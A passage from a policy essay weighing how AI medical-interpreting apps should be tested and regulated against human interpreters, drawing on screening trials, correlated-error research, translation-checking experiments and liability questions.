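Breast screening is a better model for testing an AI against professionals. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this double reading or screening with AI support. The AI scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of the scans, and two read those the AI scored as riskiest.

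Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the main result in *The Lancet*. They compared rates of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening. Some of these are tumours that the radiologists missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, and the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate a ratio of up to 1.20. AI-supported screening was therefore non-inferior, although the trial couldn't rule out an 18% increase in interval cancers. Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings with AI.

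Trials of AI interpreting would benefit from two features of MASAI. The researchers measured something close to harm rather than how often the AI agreed with radiologists. They also tested the AI as hospitals would use it, with radiologists still reading every scan, so the result doesn't show that the AI could replace them. A similar trial of interpreting would compare an interpreter working alone with, for example, an app that calls an interpreter for difficult conversations.

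It would also be much harder to run. Even with 106,000 women, the Swedish trial's main result depended on about 175 interval cancers. Researchers could find those cancers because Sweden's health service records diagnoses, but no register lists patients who took the wrong tablet because of a mistranslation.

### What a performance rule would gain and lose

The main advantage of a performance rule is that it can allow good machines while excluding bad ones. Section 1557 treats an excellent Spanish app and a very poor Burmese one the same way. A performance rule could allow the first and bar the second until it improved enough. To compare an app with professionals, a hospital would also have to measure its professionals' performance, which might show that some need more training despite their credentials.

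A credential is much easier to check than performance, though. A nurse can confirm that the person on the telephone works for an approved interpreting service, but she can't estimate an app's error rate in Amharic. Someone has to measure that beforehand, for each language and each important update, and testing in smaller languages may never be funded. A credentialed interpreter is also a person whom a court can question and a certifying body can discipline. A performance rule would need to provide for accountability separately, for instance by making the vendor liable and requiring it to keep recordings.

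A vague performance rule could easily be worse than a credential rule. If the law requires only "appropriate" or "comparable" accuracy and the vendor tests its own system, the vendor can choose easy conversations, a lenient measure and a wide margin. The hospital would lose the protection of the credential and gain little in return. A law that allowed machine interpreting would therefore have to specify who tests the system, on what material, against which interpreters and with what margin.

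Lawmakers could keep the requirement for a qualified interpreter and let a regulator make exceptions for particular languages and tasks once an independent trial supports them. Confirming appointments in Spanish would be a reasonable place to start, because trials are feasible and most mistakes are easy to correct. Discharge conversations in Amharic would have to wait for better evidence. Until then, the law could allow an app in the same emergencies in which it already allows an untrained adult.

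## Is the same accuracy enough if AI fails in different ways?

Suppose a large trial confirms that an app and a hospital's interpreters each make consequential errors in 1% of discharge instructions. The app meets the average rule, but a patient could still reasonably prefer an interpreter. An error rate doesn't show whether the same patients suffer most of the mistakes, or whether anyone is likely to notice them.

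### One mistake, repeated for every patient

Interpreters' mistakes are mostly scattered. One interpreter forgets "after a week" with one patient, and another mishears a dose the next day. An app that mistranslates a sentence will often repeat the mistake when a nurse says it again. Suppose a hospital gives each of 100 standard discharge instructions to 100 patients a year, for a total of 10,000. The arrangements below all average 100 errors a year.

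| Who interprets | Chance of a year with no errors | Chance of 300 errors or more |
|---|---|---|
| Many interpreters, each with a separate 1% chance of error every time | Almost none | Almost none |
| An app with a 1% chance of getting each standard instruction wrong for everyone | 37% | 8% |
| An app with a 1% chance of a flaw that spoils every instruction | 99% | 1% (all 10,000) |

With interpreters, the hospital would usually see between 80 and 120 errors a year. With the app in the last row, it would probably see none until a year in which every patient got a wrong instruction.

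How errors are spread matters unless every error does the same harm and the harms simply add up. For example, a patient often hears an instruction more than once. Suppose the hospital and the pharmacy each get it wrong 5% of the time. If they use different interpreters whose errors are unrelated, the patient hears it wrong both times in only 0.25% of cases. If they use the same app, this could happen in nearly 5% of cases, and the patient would have more reason to believe the mistake after hearing it twice.

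People make similar arguments about hiring software. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed mathematically that when several employers use the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall even if the algorithm is more accurate for each employer alone. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) think people worry too much about this, and point out that the number of jobs is fixed, so a shared algorithm leaves the same number of people unemployed as a variety of algorithms would. That reply doesn't apply to interpreting, because one patient's misunderstanding doesn't help another patient get a correct instruction.

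Using a different app at the pharmacy might help less than it seems. In Ding's test, four of the five systems made the same mistake with the word "march". Language models also share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to over 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had announced no connection between them. The errors of more accurate models tended to be more alike, so this problem may persist as apps improve.

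Having several models vote doesn't solve it either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model (90.5%), even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. These were multiple-choice tests, with few wrong answers to choose from. The overlap may be smaller in interpreting, because two apps that misunderstand a sentence could easily produce different mistranslations.

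### Does one correction repair every copy?

The usual reply is that a mistake shared by every copy of an AI interpreter needs only one correction. A company can update its app everywhere overnight, whereas correcting a human interpreter who has misunderstood a word for years doesn't help her colleagues.

A mistranslation in Virginia supports both sides. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the state's health department used Google Translate for the Spanish version of its website. According to the television station WAVY, "the vaccine is not required" became "la vacuna no es necesaria", which can mean that nobody needs the vaccine. The department defended the wording, saying that many Spanish speakers would understand that the vaccine wasn't mandatory. Type Investigations (2021) reports that the page stayed up for nearly a month before the department corrected it. One correction was enough, but the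 error was on a public page, whereas nobody outside the room sees how an app translates for a patient at discharge.

Wide use can make a mistake easier to find if all reports go to one place. Suppose 200 hospitals use an app that gets one instruction wrong, each hospital gives that instruction to 100 patients a year, and one affected patient in 1,000 reports the problem. The vendor can expect its first report after about 18 days. A single hospital with the same fault would wait about ten years. In both cases, about 1,000 patients get the wrong instruction before the first report, but the vendor's correction then protects later patients at all 200 hospitals. This advantage disappears if each hospital keeps its own complaints and nobody combines them.

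A correction also has to work. Waymo's driverless taxis shared a fault that let them stop for a school bus and then drive on while its red lights were still flashing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, records that every affected vehicle had received new software. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, says the recall covered 3,067 vehicles and is looking into incidents in Austin the following January. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a further inquiry in November 2026 because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the update was complete.

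The inquiry hasn't established why, and more driving or closer monitoring could account for some of the later reports. But the case shows that an update can reach every vehicle without fixing the fault in any of them. So a vendor that corrects a mistranslation should have to test the original sentence and other ways a nurse might say it.

### Do listeners notice when an app is wrong?

A fluent mistake gives listeners less warning than an interpreter's hesitation would. Several experiments have tested whether users of machine translation notice errors.

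Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, asked 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington to help a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost. The visitors read her messages with English translations, two of which contained errors, and chose the picture that matched each message. She wrote in one that she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, meaning a decorated floor, but the translation began "Write letters and signs", which suggested a wall of sticky notes.

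Visitors who knew Spanish well noticed the errors. Those with some Spanish noticed clumsy wording but not wrong meanings. Those with none didn't reliably notice either, even though other English speakers had spotted the clumsy wording when the researchers checked their materials. Only 63 visitors had no Spanish, and little was at stake for them. Still, a smaller pilot, *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018), also found that users reacted more strongly to clumsy wording than to wrong meanings. If newer apps mainly become more fluent, users could lose the one warning sign they tend to notice.

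Practice may not help people spot AI translation errors if they don't know the language. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, gave 45 people machine translations of spoken French. Participants could use points to have a professional retranslate any sentence, and lost points if they missed an error that mattered. Over 16 passages, people with intermediate or fluent French got better at choosing which sentences to have retranslated. People with only basic French didn't, and tended to request more retranslations to be safe. A nurse who speaks no Amharic would presumably learn even less from using a translation app every day.

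None of these experiments included a human interpreter, so they don't measure how much warning an interpreter's hesitation gives. That warning may be less than people think. In Nápoles and colleagues' Californian recordings, clinicians rated ad hoc interpreters slightly above in-person professionals, even though the ad hoc interpreters had a much higher error rate. An interpreter can also guess confidently to avoid embarrassment.

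### Can automatic checks catch what people miss?

A hospital can give staff extra information to help them judge a translation. The simplest check is back-translation, in which software translates the output back into the original language. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested it on 65 doctors who knew no Chinese. The doctors decided whether to give patients Google Translate's Chinese versions of 28 sentences from real discharge instructions. Some saw a back-translation, and others saw an automatic rating of how well the translation kept the meaning. The table shows how many rejected three of the bad translations.

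| Original sentence | Risk from the translation | With back-translation | With automatic rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Restart two epilepsy drugs and take a third for a week | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Avoid aspirin and similar painkillers | Mild | 31% | 23% |

Back-translation was much better at revealing dangerous errors, but doctors with the automatic ratings made better decisions overall, once the researchers took the doctors' confidence into account. The ratings mainly helped them accept good translations, and wrongly marked two of the nine translations that carried at least a moderate risk as consistent with the original. A hospital would probably want both checks.

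Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, found that another check worked at least as well as back-translation alone. Software generated questions about the original text, then showed answers based on the original beside answers based on the back-translation. English speakers who used it judged correctly 77% of the time whether a Spanish translation was safe to share, compared with 72% for back-translation alone. Half of the translations were unsafe, so guessing would have scored 50%. With most of the aids tested, people were still worse at recognising bad translations than good ones.

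Both experiments used written text, which people can reread. In a live conversation, a back-translation after every sentence would add to the delay, so it would make sense to use it only for doses, allergies and instructions to stop a medicine.

Another model could check everything in the background, but it will find fewer errors if it makes the same mistakes as the app. Suppose an app makes 50 errors in 1,000 sentences and the checker would normally catch 80% of them, or 40. If the checker misses half of the 50 because it makes the same mistakes, and catches 80% of the rest, it finds only 20. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) provides some evidence that models can share errors. On 46 difficult science questions, an OpenAI model and several of Anthropic's Claude models sometimes chose the same wrong answers, and did so consistently when the researchers repeated the questions. The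 sample was small, but agreement between an app and its checker isn't proof that a translation is correct.

Recordings let people find errors later. If a bilingual reviewer hears the next morning that the app left out "after a week", the hospital can phone the patient in time to correct the instruction, but the review would come too late to prevent an overdose the night before. Hospitals could get the same benefit by recording human interpreters, but an app makes recordings cheap to produce, and a hospital buying one could require them.

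### Who answers for an error?

A court can put an interpreter under oath and ask her why she chose a word. A patient she has harmed may be able to sue, and her professional body can take away her credential. Braun and Singureanu list AI's lack of professional agency and accountability among its basic differences from human interpreting. Which of these protections could a vendor replace?

Compensation is probably the easiest. A company may have more money and better insurance than a freelance interpreter, so a patient could be better off suing the company. But this depends on the contract, because a company that sells its app "for general information only" will argue that the hospital took the risk. A hospital could refuse to buy an interpreting app from any company that won't accept liability for errors in normal use.

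A good log could also be better evidence than an interpreter's memory. If somebody had kept the text from the app in the Cruz-Zamora case, an expert could have checked what the driver was agreeing to. But a log can't show that a witness looked confused, or that a word has another meaning in his village. An interpreter may be able to point this out while there is still time to ask another question.

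Suspending the app is the closest equivalent to taking away an interpreter's credential. It would cost the vendor money, but it would also take the service away from every hospital that uses it. Regulators might hesitate to suspend the app if those hospitals no longer had enough interpreters to manage without it. Fines would leave the service running, but they would have to cost the vendor more than it saves by not fixing the fault.

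Audits could detect errors that recur across a whole system, which professional discipline rarely does. NHTSA can examine the behaviour of a whole fleet, and it returned to the school bus fault when new incidents raised doubts about the correction. Nobody routinely investigates whether all the interpreters in a country make the same mistake. An interpreter's accountability also does little for a patient who never learns of the interpreter's error. Liability, logs and audits could therefore provide most of the accountability that professional discipline does, but only if a law or contract requires them before the hospital starts using the app.

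### Equal on average, worse for the same people

An average error rate can hide bad results for some speakers of a language, as well as for whole languages. Suppose 100 patients who speak the same language each make ten visits, and errors affect 50 of the 1,000 visits. If the interpreter changes from visit to visit, most patients would have errors in one visit or none. An app with the same error rate might fail on every visit for five patients with an unusual accent, or with slurred speech after a stroke, and work perfectly for the other 95.

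*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) examined how often the same people get bad results from several AI systems. Systems that shared training data were more likely to fail the same people, and the effect was generally stronger for individuals than for groups such as a race or gender. Reporting results by language and accent is useful, but it may still miss some of the people an app repeatedly fails. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also mention differences between recording devices. An interpreting app could work on a new phone but fail on a hospital ward's old tablet.

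Concentrated errors can be easier to fix, though. If the hospital identifies the five patients, it can book interpreters for them and use the app for everyone else. Hedden and Raghavan similarly suggest that discrimination in hiring may be easier to detect and remove when a single algorithm produces the results. But the hospital has to look for these patients, because someone whose speech the app has never interpreted correctly may be unable to use it to complain.

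### How much safer do people want machines to be?

All of this could justify a stricter limit on errors for AI than for interpreters, and surveys suggest that the public would want one anyway. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) asked 499 people which levels of traffic risk they would accept. Respondents considered self-driving cars tolerable only if they were four to five times as safe as cars with human drivers. Half wanted a risk about 100 times lower than the current one. Feinberg and colleagues' interpreters made clinically significant errors in 4.8% of passages. If hospitals required a four- to fivefold improvement on that rate, the limit for an app would be about 1%.

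These figures probably don't apply to interpreting. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found that people demand very safe self-driving cars partly because they distrust algorithms and partly because they think they drive better than average. Few patients who need an interpreter think they could interpret better than one. Their distrust of algorithms could still matter, but surveys about cars can't show how much safety they would give up to avoid waiting an hour for an interpreter.

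A better argument for strictness is that some people can't choose their interpreter. A defendant has to accept whatever interpreting the court provides. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose as from those imposed on them. The ratio was rough, but most people would agree that an institution owes more care to someone who can't refuse. This also applies when the interpreter is a bad human one, so the argument supports better interpreting of every kind. It counts specifically against AI when a court saves money by switching and the defendant bears the extra risk.

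### The charge of a double standard

Critics of stricter rules argue that a wrong dose harms a patient just as much whether a person or an app made the mistake. If an app and an interpreter cause the same amount of harm, they say, rejecting the app means preferring one set of injuries to another for no good reason.

Delay also does harm. Kalra and Groves (2017), at the research organisation RAND, modelled two policies for self-driving cars. One allowed the cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. The first policy saved more lives in nearly all of their scenarios. In the hypothetical hospital described earlier, relatives made consequential errors in 20% of visits and the AI in 10%. If the hospital has 6,000 visits a year with no professional, waiting two years for a better AI would mean 1,200 more visits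 with such an error than using the current one. The argument doesn't apply where the AI would replace professionals who make fewer errors.

The charge of a double standard is fair against only some strict rules. Suppose people catch half of interpreters' errors but only a quarter of the app's. The app then has to make a third fewer errors than interpreters to leave the same number uncaught. Requiring that is consistent, because it holds both to the same level of harm. But a hospital that required the app to make only a fifth as many errors as interpreters would be applying a double standard unless it had another reason, such as a serious risk that one fault would affect thousands of patients.

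Some people object that the human level is too low a standard once machines can do better. If the best app makes consequential errors in 2% of instructions and interpreters do so in 5%, approving another app that only matches the interpreters allows 3 avoidable errors in every 100 instructions. Courts have long accepted this kind of reasoning. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeal court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few other tugs carried radios, but the judges ruled that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful precaution.

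If apps reach that point, the same argument will apply to human interpreters. A hospital would need a reason to use an interpreter who makes 5 errors when an app would make 2. The reason might be that the patient is frightened or that the interpreter's errors are less dangerous.

### Alternatives to a human baseline

An absolute limit on harm avoids the question of which humans to test. A regulator could require that interpreters, human or machine, make no more than one dangerous dose error in 10,000 instructions. A hospital with bad interpreters then couldn't use them to justify a bad app. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 30,000 varied instructions without such an error to show that an app meets the limit. The main danger is that neither professionals nor apps meet it. If professionals make three dangerous errors in 10,000 instructions and the best app makes two, the limit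 excludes both, and interpreting falls to a relative, such as the patient's daughter, unless the law also prohibits that.

Another option is to require the best method that is reasonably achievable. British safety law works roughly like this, since employers generally have to reduce a risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate. The standard rises as technology improves, and it never leaves the patient without any interpreting. But someone has to decide what counts as disproportionate. Suppose a telephone interpreter costs $70 for a discharge conversation and makes a consequential error in 5% of them, while an app costs $1 and does so in 10%. Choosing the interpreter costs an extra $1,380 for each conversation in which it prevents a consequential error. If one such error in 100 injures somebody, that is $138,000 per injury prevented. Whether this is too much depends on the injury,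 and a hospital might well pay it to prevent brain damage but not a day of nausea.

A hospital could also judge a human and an AI as a team, with the app interpreting most conversations and passing the uncertain ones to a person. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose setting a target for the whole team and then finding the least human review that meets it. They tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone had developed kidney damage after a scan. Two systems had almost the same accuracy alone, 72.8% and 72.5%, but needed different amounts of review to reach a target of 76%. Clinicians had to review 39.2% of cases for the slightly more accurate system and only 29.6% for the other, so a hospital that compared only accuracy would have picked the system that needed more supervision.

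The arrangement works well only if the app passes on most of the conversations it would get wrong. The figures in the next table are invented. The app alone would make errors in 100 of 1,000 conversations, and interpreters would make errors in 50. The app passes 300 conversations to interpreters, who get 15 of them wrong.

| Share of the app's errors that fall in the 300 conversations | App's remaining errors | Interpreters' errors | Total |
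|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (no better than chance) | 70 | 15 | 85 |
| 60% | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| 80% | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| 95% | 5 | 15 | 20 |

The app and interpreters together make fewer errors than interpreters alone if more than 65% of the app's errors are in the conversations it passes on. An app that makes twice as many errors as a professional could therefore still improve the service. But the conversations the app is uncertain about are probably harder for people too. If interpreters got 30 of those 300 wrong, the share would have to exceed 80%. This arrangement would also miss the app's confident mistakes, like the shared ones in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*.

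The READY framework may also be easier to apply to patients' records than to live speech, because a clinician can review a doubtful record the next day, while an interpreter has to join the conversation within a minute or two and be told what the app has already said. In this example, the hospital would still need interpreters for 300 of every 1,000 conversations, including some at nine in the evening. That is 70% fewer than without the app, but if no interpreter answers when the app flags a possible error, the nurse has only the app, which makes errors in 10% of conversations.
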